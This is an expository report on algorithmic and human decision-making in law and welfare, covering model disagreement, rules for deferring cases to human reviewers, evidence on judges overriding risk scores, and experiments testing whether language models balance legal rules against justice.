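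Similarly accurate models sometimes disagree less. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) trained many similarly accurate models to predict who would return to prison for a new crime within five years. They used records of about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where officials have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. The models agreed with one another much more often than they would in the theoretical worst case.

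Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. Nobody would then be classed as high-risk merely because of which model officials had picked. But an outside audit found that RisCanvi missed many people who went on to reoffend, and always choosing the lowest estimate could add to that number. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as in the judge's decision about Daniel's bail.

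Agreement between models is weak evidence that a prediction is right. Models may agree because they make the same mistakes, as language models from different companies often do. In the seasonal worker example, every accurate model would refuse all 1,000 borrowers with irregular income, so there would be no disagreement. Conformal prediction would not flag this irreducible error either. With a coverage target of 85 per cent, it would give all 1,000 a prediction set containing only "default", which is right for 900 people and wrong for every seasonal worker.

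### When the prediction is right

All three signals concern the outcome a model predicts, so they cannot show whether acting on a correct prediction would be just. The camera that turns ambulances away from the park may have learned from thousands of pictures of them. Each new ambulance would then look typical, "vehicle" would be the only plausible label, and other accurate models would give the same label, so nothing would alert a guard. If the camera had seen few ambulances, a high atypicality score might bring one to the guard's attention, but the same would be true of an unusual ice-cream van.

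Undue harshness is just as hard to detect this way. A model could correctly find with high confidence that the Dutch mother had not documented €1,000 of her childcare costs, and her records could look ordinary, but none of the signals would reflect the €10,000 she would have to repay. To notice either problem, an institution needs to know the rule's purpose and how applying it would affect the person.

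## Passing doubtful cases to human decision-makers

Passing a flagged case to a person helps if that person is more likely than the model to be right, or has the authority to excuse someone whom the rule treats too harshly. Researchers have mostly studied whether people are more accurate, which depends a great deal on what those people know and how they work.

### When a system should defer

Deferral is a system's choice to pass a case to a person instead of deciding it. The basic rule is to defer when:

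expected loss if the model decides > expected loss if the person decides + cost of review

The expected loss is the probability of a wrong decision multiplied by the harm it would do. Take the bank whose model refuses 1,000 applicants with irregular income, including 100 seasonal workers who would repay. If each wrong decision costs £1,000, the model's error rate of one in ten gives an expected loss of £100 per case. A loan officer who phones the applicants to ask what they do for a living might be wrong about only 2 per cent, an expected loss of £20. Each review also takes £30 of staff time, which brings the total to £50, so the bank should defer to her. If she sees only the form that the model used, she can do no better than the model on average, and the review would raise the total to at least £130.

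The model predicts with 90 per cent confidence that each applicant will default, so a bank that reviews only predictions below 80 per cent confidence would miss these cases. The deferral rule catches them because it is also based on how well a person would judge them.

The bank has to estimate both losses from past cases in which it knows what a person decided and what the right answer was. It could train one model to predict the outcome and another to predict when the loan officer will be right, then compare the two. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed instead training a single model with an extra answer, "defer". For each past case, training rewards the model for putting probability on the right answer. If the person decided correctly, it also rewards the model for putting probability on "defer". Once trained, the model hands a case to a person whenever "defer" gets the highest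 score. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this method arrives at the rule above when all mistakes are equally bad and review is free.

Training the model this way also lets it specialise. A small model that cannot be accurate about everyone can focus on the cases that human decision-makers handle badly and leave the rest to them.

The method works less well for atypical people. The bank never learns whether its staff were right to refuse someone, and one deep-sea diver is too few to show whether the model or the loan officer is more accurate about divers. If the model assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction about a rare kind of person, the system will underestimate the model's expected loss and keep the case instead of passing it to a loan officer.

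### The broken leg

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic reason for overriding a formula. In his example, an equation uses facts such as a professor's age and academic subject to calculate a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, nobody sensible would stick with the equation.

The equation leaves out broken legs because hardly any of the professors in its data had one. A person doesn't need such data to know that someone with a broken leg is unlikely to go out for the evening. Similarly, anyone who hears that Daniel missed a court hearing because he was in the hospital can see that this makes the missed hearing much less worrying.

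Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker than a broken leg. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, points out that judges can notice things the data omit, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. But a defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness can also affect the decision, and these may have little or nothing to do with risk. A judge influenced by tiredness may feel just as sure that the formula missed something.

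In a 1989 article, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reported that clinicians who could override a formula found too many exceptions, so they made more wrong corrections than right ones.

### Counting corrections and new mistakes

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 exceptional cases wrong. It flags 1,000 cases for human review, including 150 of the exceptions. The reviewers correct 90 of these 150 errors (60 per cent), but they also overturn 85 of the 850 sound decisions (10 per cent), so the 1,000 reviews produce a net gain of five correct decisions.

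Small changes in the flags or the reviewers make a large difference:

| Situation | Mistakes corrected | Sound decisions overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| Reviewers overturn 4% of sound decisions, not 10% | 90 | 34 | 56 |
| Flagged cases include 100 exceptions, not 150 | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| Reviewers look at all 10,000 decisions | 120 | 980 | −860 |

Review reduces the number of mistakes only if enough of the flagged cases are exceptions. With these reviewers, the share must be above 0.1 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 14 per cent. In the original example it is 15 per cent, so review reduces mistakes only slightly. Reviewing every case adds far more mistakes than it removes, because only 2 per cent of all cases are exceptions and even careful reviewers have thousands of chances to overturn a sound decision.

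These sums give every mistake the same weight. If the exceptions are people wrongly refused a benefit, and a wrong refusal does four times as much harm as a wrong payment, the 90 corrections easily outweigh the 85 wrong payments.

### Bail judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on overrides. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm added up points for facts such as age and previous arrests, then recommended release or detention. The judges could override its recommendation for any reason. They detained 12 per cent of the people it recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

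Judges who detain more people will see less misconduct (missed hearings or new arrests). To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, but the court's rota gave judges similar mixes of cases, and some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers could plot misconduct against release rates and extend the line to estimate how much there would be if judges released everybody.

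An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Around 69 per cent did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although that estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 per cent would have done so. Out of every 100 defendants, the judges therefore detained 17, and about 13 of the others committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 15 if the judges had detained nobody.

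The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the others. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used, but they differed in how they used other information.

The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct strongly. They also overreacted when an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money when deciding whether to require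 cash bail, and less to demographic facts such as race.

The stronger judges were also more likely to release people on conditions such as drug treatment or supervision. Some of their advantage may therefore come from preventing misconduct rather than predicting it.

These results do not show what judges could do under better conditions. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The judges rarely asked questions, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender said little. A judge working this way would probably never learn that Daniel had been in hospital.

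### How recommendations change decisions

A recommendation can influence people even when it gives them no new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 criminal cases in Kentucky, where a court officer described each case to a judge by phone. Officers could already tell judges whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From June 2011 they had to tell them, and a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

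Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50 per cent. Part of the increase may have come from judges who had not previously used the risk levels, but Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, she estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with only minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk must already have been obvious.

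Her explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature. The data fit this explanation but do not measure blame directly. If she is right, a reviewer who sees the model's recommended answer next to a flagged case has a personal reason to agree with it, because the reviewer will be held responsible for an override that goes wrong.

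Kentucky's recommendation of leniency was as much a political choice as a prediction. About 90 per cent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but only 32 per cent had been getting lenient bail. Legislators could have used the same scores to recommend leniency for far fewer people.

A score without a recommendation may have much less influence. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two similarly accurate models to predict admission, one on a single year's applications and the other on two years'. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10, and the two models' scores differed for 73 per cent of applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one randomly chosen model.

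When the models disagreed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher if the higher score was shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment rules out an average effect much above one point. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so an effect of one point would still be about a quarter of their chance of admission.

The officers may have ignored the scores, or used them but disregarded small differences. They also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to focus. Either way, an applicant's outcome did not depend much on which model the university happened to use. But the officers did not know that the models disagreed, so the experiment cannot show whether a warning about an uncertain score would have led them to look more closely.

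### A trial in child protection

The best evidence that people and an algorithm can work well together comes from a randomised trial in a Colorado county. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children whom teachers, doctors, police and others had reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated each child's chance of going into foster care within two years.

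The score summarised the family's history with the agency and other social services but did not include the new allegation, which the team had just read aloud. A child with no history could therefore get a low score even if the report contained a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law required the agency to investigate. Managers had trained the teams to expect such cases, so the teams knew to look in the allegation for facts that could justify overriding the score.

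Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions involving injuries. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. A broader index of harm, combining six types of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, and the corresponding chance was about 5 per cent. The total number of investigations did not rise.

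The teams chose better among children with similar scores, though surprisingly they did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than the corresponding children in the control group. When the score was available, the teams wrote about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's past let the workers focus more on the present allegation.

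Almost all the benefit was in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This supports the idea behind deferral, that human effort is most valuable in doubtful cases. However, the trial did not test deferral itself, because people decided every case.

The trial also didn't include a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone, which would have been illegal. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They conclude in their abstract that people and the algorithm together would do better than automation. But when they used a best-case estimate for the algorithm, the difference in children's health was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence is stronger on who gets investigated, because following the scores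 would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children.

The results of the bail study and the child-protection trial can both be true, because Angelova and colleagues tested whether people improve on an algorithm, while Grimon and Mills mainly tested whether an algorithm improves on people. The working conditions also differed greatly. The social workers discussed each case as a group and knew an important fact that the score left out.

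### Decisions that fit no simple rule

If people override rules because of facts that the data lack, those facts should turn up in the decisions that are hardest to predict. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates either released people on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or demanded money.

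For each magistrate, the researchers used a program to find all the simple decision trees that predict that magistrate's decisions about as well as possible. A decision tree is a short series of questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 and whether they have missed court before. The researchers then picked out the decisions that none of these trees predicted correctly, which made up about 18 per cent of cases overall and between 2 and 33 per cent for each magistrate.

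The researchers read the court forms for 100 of these decisions and could explain all of them. Some forms had errors, such as ticks next to two incompatible types of bail. In other cases the magistrate knew about charges or custody outside the county, which the data did not cover. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him. The rest involved details that the data were too crude to show. For example, two men with no relevant record faced the same category of family assault charge. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, while the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate released only the first on a personal bond.

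Manchanda and colleagues describe all of these cases as noise, which makes sense if the aim is to find the rule a magistrate normally follows. But an individual hearing is supposed to bring out differences like the one between the two assaults.

The researchers did not check what the defendants did afterwards, so the study does not show that these decisions were right. The forms also record only the reasons magistrates chose to write down, and a magistrate who decided out of irritation would be unlikely to admit it.

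Once the researchers had removed the unexplained cases, which were the ones simple trees got wrong, such trees matched at least 85 per cent of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Because of that removal, the figure overstates how well the trees fit. In a separate test on closely matched cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent of the time. The outcome of a case passed to a human reviewer may therefore depend heavily on who the reviewer is.

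### Information, time and authority

An institution that wants reviewers to correct a model's mistakes has to give them information the model lacks. The social workers knew about the new allegation, and the Harris County magistrates heard about arrests elsewhere. Lee and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and others in which child-welfare call workers were less likely to follow a score when the computer displayed the wrong one, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could presumably tell from the rest of the case that something was wrong, but a reviewer who has only the score and the form behind it can't check the score this way.

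Some of this information belongs in the model's data. If magistrates keep learning about charges in neighbouring counties, adding those records would be better than relying on someone to mention them at a hearing. Reviewers can then concentrate on facts too rare or varied for a form to cover.

They also need time to find these facts. Five minutes is hardly enough to read a case file, and even at that pace 1,000 flagged cases take about 83 hours. At 30 minutes each, they take 500 hours. An institution without that much reviewer time would do better to flag fewer cases than to rush them. Suppose the 500 most doubtful cases in the earlier example contain 120 of the exceptions. The same reviewers would correct 72 mistakes and overturn 38 sound decisions, for a net gain of 34 instead of five, with half the work.

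European regulators already say that a reviewer must also have the authority to change the result. The Kentucky example suggests that this authority is not enough if reviewers expect to be blamed for using it. An institution could ask reviewers for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the model, so that agreeing is not the easy option. It could also have them write down their own view before they see the model's recommendation.

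Giving everyone the same authority may be a mistake, however. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits every judge, since the best judges improve on the algorithm and most do not. Letting only the best judges override freely would be difficult, because they are hard to identify. The judges in the study had about 600 cases each on average, and even that was generally too few to measure one judge's performance reliably. Training may be more practical. The researchers suggest teaching judges which extra facts are relevant and telling them what happened to people they released.

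Any institution can estimate its net gain from human review by following up a sample of overrides to see how many were right, and by sending reviewers a random sample of unflagged cases to see how many exceptions the flags miss. Without these checks, it may assume that review is working simply because reviewers sometimes disagree with the model.

### When mercy counts as a mistake

Most of these studies evaluate decisions by what happened next, such as whether a defendant came back to court. This is a fair way to test whether a reviewer corrects wrong predictions, but it can make a decision to spare someone undue harshness look like a failure.

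Suppose the algorithm rates a mother as high-risk, but a judge releases her because her children have nobody else to look after them. If she misses a hearing, the release counts against the judge's measured skill. This was a reasonable way to measure skill in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law there let bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. To check whether judges might have had other aims, the researchers also compared defendants of different races, ages and levels of education, and found similar results. Those comparisons would not reveal whether judges were lenient towards people with particular family problems.

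The difficulty is greater in sentencing, where judges may lawfully consider more than risk. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia and, according to a summary by Lee and colleagues, found that they were lenient towards young defendants despite the defendants' high risk scores. These decisions look poor as predictions, because young people do reoffend more often. But youth is also a long-standing reason for a lighter sentence, because a young person may be less to blame.

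In the earlier example, reviewers overturned 85 decisions that were correct under the rule. Suppose the rule was unduly harsh in 40 of those cases and the reviewers were right to give relief. Those 40 then count as corrections and only 45 as mistakes, so the net gain is 90 + 40 − 45, or 85. If undue harshness doesn't count as something to correct, the net gain from the same decisions is only five.

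A system that learns when to defer has the same problem if its losses measure only factual accuracy. It would never refer the Dutch mother's case to an official, because her shortfall was real. The tax office could instead count a demand for €10,000 over a €1,000 shortfall as a serious loss even when the facts are correct. The system would then send her case to an official with the power to reclaim less.

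## How language models decide when law and justice conflict

A language model could read a letter from the Dutch mother, compare her €1,000 shortfall with the €10,000 demand, and describe the demand as disproportionate. But a model that notices a hardship may still not grant relief for it, and several researchers have tested what language models do when a legal rule conflicts with justice in a particular case.

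### The debate over machine judges

Much of the debate predates today's language models. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), the law professors Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman distinguished equitable justice, which relies on a judge's moral discretion, from codified justice, which favours standard treatment. They predicted that AI would push courts towards codified justice because it is efficient and at least looks impartial. They also expected AI to change what people want from courts. People used to fast, uniform decisions may come to value uniformity more and mercy less, which would make machine judges still more attractive.

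Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, raised a related worry in a lecture the same year. He said that an algorithm is a closed system, so it may leave out something that matters in a particular case. He doubted that programmers could write in the corrections that equity makes. Aristotle had made much the same point about lawgivers. A language model can consider circumstances that nobody listed, so the objection now depends on how much weight the model gives them.

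In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed evaluating AI judges by their output. In his test, a program and several people write opinions on the same cases, and experienced lawyers assess them without knowing who wrote which. If the program's opinions are as persuasive as the average human competitor's, Volokh would accept it as a judge, regardless of how it works. The assessors could mark down an opinion that ignored a serious hardship, so the test leaves room for equity. However, it rewards persuasive writing, and a fluent opinion can defend an unjust result.

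John Tasioulas replied that how a judge reaches a decision matters as well as what the decision is. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), he argued that people have reason to want a judge who can justify a decision to them, answer for it, and live under the law as they do. A machine that released prisoners at random would not be showing mercy, even if it freed someone who deserved it.

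Eric Posner, a law professor who has run two of the main experiments, accepts part of this argument. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. An earlier experiment with a war-crimes case suggested that human judges can fall short of Tasioulas's ideal in the same way.

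### The war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge received one of four versions of the file. The precedent either supported or went against the defendant's argument, and legally irrelevant details portrayed him either sympathetically or unsympathetically.

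The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's characteristics. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that when 91 students from elite American law schools took part in the same experiment, the precedent influenced them and the defendant did not.

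In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and compared it with 31 of the judges. GPT-4o behaved like the students. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal did not. Various prompts failed to make it decide more like the judges, and the researchers concluded that it was a formalist.

Thirty-one judges are a small sample. With about 15 in each group, a gap of 30 percentage points would appear by chance roughly one time in ten, so the precedent may have had an effect on the judges that the study was too small to detect. The gap between the two defendants is much harder to explain by chance. Researchers can run GPT-4o on the case as many times as they like, but extra runs show only how consistently one model decides this one case.

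### The car accident

Posner and Saran's second study used an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters* (2022). In the original experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim of a person injured in a car accident. Some judges had to apply Wyoming's rule, which selects the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to apply South Dakota's more flexible standard, which selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

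Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, and no evidence that sympathy did. The researchers' own summary, which Lutzi (2023) published in *Law Matters*, adds that the judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs. Judges who were supposed to use the flexible standard also tended to decide as the older rule would have required.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this case to newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, although some other models made errors. The judges reached it 52 per cent of the time, and choosing between the two states at random would average 50 per cent.

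"Error" here means a departure from the law as the researchers understood it. That measure is reasonable for the Wyoming rule, since the place of an accident is usually clear. But the South Dakota standard requires a judge to weigh several connections, and Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge who reaches a different answer may be using the discretion it allows.

The study is better evidence about technical accuracy than about equity. Sympathy did not detectably affect the judges, so there is little reason to think they departed from the law out of mercy. Applying one state's law instead of the other's was not obviously unjust either. GPT-5 applied a fairly dry body of law more reliably than judges who had less than an hour and were probably out of practice at such questions.

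Scoring judges by how often they agree with the law also counts mercy as a mistake, as some measures of human review do, and gives a perfect score to any judge who never makes an exception. To tell whether a judge's departures from the law are improvements, researchers need cases where they know that the law and justice conflict.

### Telling a model to follow the law or do justice

Ori Katz and Eyal Zamir wrote cases of this kind. They had first studied people, in four experiments reported in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (2025). The experiments compared "hard cases", in which the formal rule conflicts with the equities, with easy cases without that conflict. They also tested whether people decide differently when they have to give reasons, or after seeing how a court decided an earlier case. According to Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*, judges who had to justify their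 decisions in writing kept closer to the legal rules.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments used short written cases and produced about 50,000 decisions. The human participants balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice.

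Neither asking the models for reasons nor giving them precedents had much effect. The result for precedents seems inconsistent with the war-crimes appeal, in which GPT-4o followed precedent. Perhaps the war-crimes precedent helped to settle what the law was, whereas the precedents in the study of people showed a court following a formal rule or departing from it. If the 2026 study used similar precedents, a model that had already decided to apply the rule would have learned little from them.

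Katz and Zamir also asked the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding for themselves. Both prompts made the models somewhat less formalist, but the models remained far more rigid than people.

The models may have taken their instructions more literally than the human participants did. "Follow the law" can mean "apply the rule as written" or "decide as a good judge would", and the participants may have understood it the second way. That would make the models' formalism less of a failure, because an institution that wants a rule applied strictly has good reason to want its instructions obeyed, but it would not make them good at equity. The Court of Chancery started from the ordinary rule and departed from it under certain conditions, so it never had to choose between law and justice as a whole.

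If a model puts law or justice first depending on its prompt, whoever writes the prompt makes that choice. In a tax office, that official would settle thousands of cases without considering any of them. If the prompt said to follow the law, as officials then understood it, the model would probably demand the full €10,000 from the Dutch mother. If it said to do justice, the model might reduce her debt sensibly, but it might also give too little weight to the rules in the next case, where a parent had lied.

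The models also varied much less than people did, which Katz and Zamir regard as generally a virtue, with some drawbacks. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* similarly found that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave more consistent sentences than 123 retired judges did in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, so a model scored well by sentencing close to that average, whether or not the average was just.

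Consistency keeps people's outcomes from depending on which judge they get. But if a model refuses relief to one person whom a rule treats too harshly, it will probably refuse everyone in the same position, and none of them can hope for a more sympathetic judge. When judges disagree, a higher court or a legislature can also see that the rule may need another look.

Katz found a similar contrast outside the courtroom, in contract experiments described in Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*. People sometimes gave up their rights, or even shared a loss, when the other party was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both lawful and right. The human participants were closer to Aristotle's equitable person, who takes less than their share even with the law on their side.

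### Wisdom or bias

In passages of *Judge AI* quoted by Norton and Rapoport (2025), Posner and Saran interpret the gap between judges and models as a sign of the judges' wisdom. They argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral, social or policy results. They add that GPT-4o decided much as the law students did, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals too.

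The comparison with students is suggestive, but it assumes that professional judges are better than students at what the experiment measured. Experience may teach judges when a rule needs an exception, but it may also make them more confident in their feelings about a defendant, or better at finding legal arguments for a conclusion they already favour.

Others see the same behaviour as bias, and psychologists and lawyers have found many examples of it. Katz's *Reducing Sympathy Bias* describes an earlier experiment in which judges had to decide whether pasting a fake visa into a genuine passport counted as forging an identification document. Some read that the immigrant had come to track down a person who stole from a drug cartel, and others that he had come to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. The motive influenced the judges' answers, although it could only be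 a reason for a lighter sentence and had no bearing on whether he had forged a document.

In one case from Katz's own experiments, participants judged whether leaving out plastic containers of drinking water was littering. The water was for hikers in one version and for drug smugglers in the other. Sympathy affected the judgments of 300 laypeople in all four cases he tested and of 339 legal practitioners in two, sometimes without appearing in the practitioners' written reasons. It had less influence when he told participants to go by the plain meaning of the text than when he told them to consider the drafter's intention or sensible policy. Instructions can therefore make people more formalist too, which Katz counts as a way of reducing bias.

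Equity gives relief when a rule fits a case badly, and a defendant's likeability is not enough to show that it does. In the war-crimes appeal, nothing about the more sympathetic man made the law a worse fit for his conduct. If two defendants did the same thing and only the more likeable one wins his appeal, the judge has created the inequality that rules exist to prevent. Bias is therefore the more convincing explanation for that experiment's results.

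The visa case is harder to classify. If a finding of forgery would lead to a sentence far too severe for a father trying to save his daughter, a judge with no other way to help him might stretch the definition of forgery. The judge would be trying to correct undue harshness, but would be hiding it, and the next defendant would face a distorted definition. Lewis's proposal to let judges make exceptions openly, with a duty to explain them, is partly a response to such decisions.

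Katz and Zamir's hard cases give the judges' defenders better evidence, because in these cases the rule conflicts with justice, instead of one party just being more appealing. But the experiments cannot show that people struck the right balance, because Katz and Zamir designed their method for questions with no single demonstrably correct answer. Katz proposes assessing AI decisions by their accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. The models did well on consistency and badly on sensitivity to the circumstances of the case.

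A judge's authority also matters, and simply choosing who wins does not capture it. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, told Rapoport that she will "hold [her] nose" and follow the law when it compels a bad result. She may add a footnote objecting to the outcome or urge a higher court to reconsider. But she noted that bankruptcy judges have limited power to do equity. A model that followed a binding rule against its own view of justice would be doing what Norton does in most cases, and would fail only if it did so where the law allowed relief.

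### Newer models and other evidence

Posner argues that the models are formalist because they learn the "official story" of law. Judges justify their decisions with rules and precedents, and those justifications fill the law reports. The war-crimes judges left the defendant's character out of their written reasons, so a model trained on such opinions would learn how precedent affects decisions but not how sympathy does. Posner and his colleagues have not tested this explanation directly. It also leaves out the many novels, news stories and arguments in a model's training data that describe people bending rules for good reasons.

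Other experiments suggest that models can recognise when a rule's wording and purpose conflict. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments on judging whether someone had broken a rule. At least some models responded to both the rule's text and its purpose, much as people do, including in newly written cases. Re and Solow-Niederman, among others, had doubted that machines could pick out features of a case that are new but plainly relevant. These results weaken that doubt, particularly for cases where applying a rule defeats its purpose, such as the ban that keeps an ambulance out of a park. They are less informative about cases where a rule serves its purpose but is unduly harsh.

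Sympathy can sway models too. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, for the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of a person's character because someone has wronged them. The models showed a larger effect than people did, although they were less prone to the halo effect, in which one favourable impression influences other judgements. The finding that a sympathetic defendant did not sway GPT-4o in one appeal may therefore not apply to other models, or to sympathy for victims.

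Models also differ in how they treat legal obligations. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner reports that GPT-5 advised breaking a contract 100 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software. American law often lets a party break a contract and pay damages, so both models' advice could have legal support, even though it differs on how much a promise matters. A court or company that chooses one of these models is also choosing how much weight the advice it receives will give to promises.

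A single model's answers may even conflict with one another. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal language were unstable and often did not match human judgements. A later study, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), found that models tracked people's views of what is reasonable fairly well across 25 questions, but that their answers varied much less than people's. GPT-5's perfect record on one choice-of-law problem does not show how consistent its answers would be if a lawyer reworded an ambiguous question.

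The three models in Katz and Zamir's study date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Results from October 2026 suggest that newer models can take on different approaches to judging. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to predict how individual justices had answered the main legal question in 110 divided US Supreme Court decisions. Instead of a justice's name, the models got a profile of the justice's legal philosophy, drawn from past opinions, which covered matters such as natural law versus legal positivism.

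Without a profile, the models sided with the majority about 91 per cent of the time, and they may have memorised some of the outcomes. Their overall accuracy was exactly 50 per cent because each case contributed one majority opinion and one dissent. With the profile, accuracy rose from 9 to 41 per cent on dissenting justices and fell from 91 to 83 per cent on justices in the majority. Overall accuracy rose to 62 per cent on average and to 71 per cent for the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

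Even the best model mispredicted a justice's vote in nearly three cases out of ten, and predicting a vote is easier than deciding when a rule should give way. But the models shifted their answers in the right direction when given a description of how a judge weighs legal sources, so strict formalism may be a default that developers can change. On *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark that also penalises discretion with no basis in law, several newer commercial models gave overly rigid answers in only about 5 to 12 per cent of cases.

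## Teaching language models to make exceptions

Several research teams have tried to make language models less rigid, using prompts, extra training and systems that gather facts before a model decides. The companies that build these models also publish principles about when a model should follow a rule and when it should use judgement.

### Ten everyday rules

A shirt company accepts returns only if the shirt is in its original condition. A customer wants to return one that arrived torn. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) put this case and nine others to 303 Americans and to 13 language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

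Each case had six versions, which mostly differed in how badly they broke the rule. In one case, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and has set a limit of $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. Each person saw one randomly chosen version of every case, so about 50 people judged each of the 60 versions.

| Rule | Situation | People who would make an exception |
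|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $10 for flour | It costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
| Stop at a red light | Someone has fainted up ahead and the road is empty | 83.3% |
| Immediate food stamps only for families with $150 a month or less | The family has $151 | 79.1% |
| Returns only in original condition | The shirt arrived torn | 72.7% |
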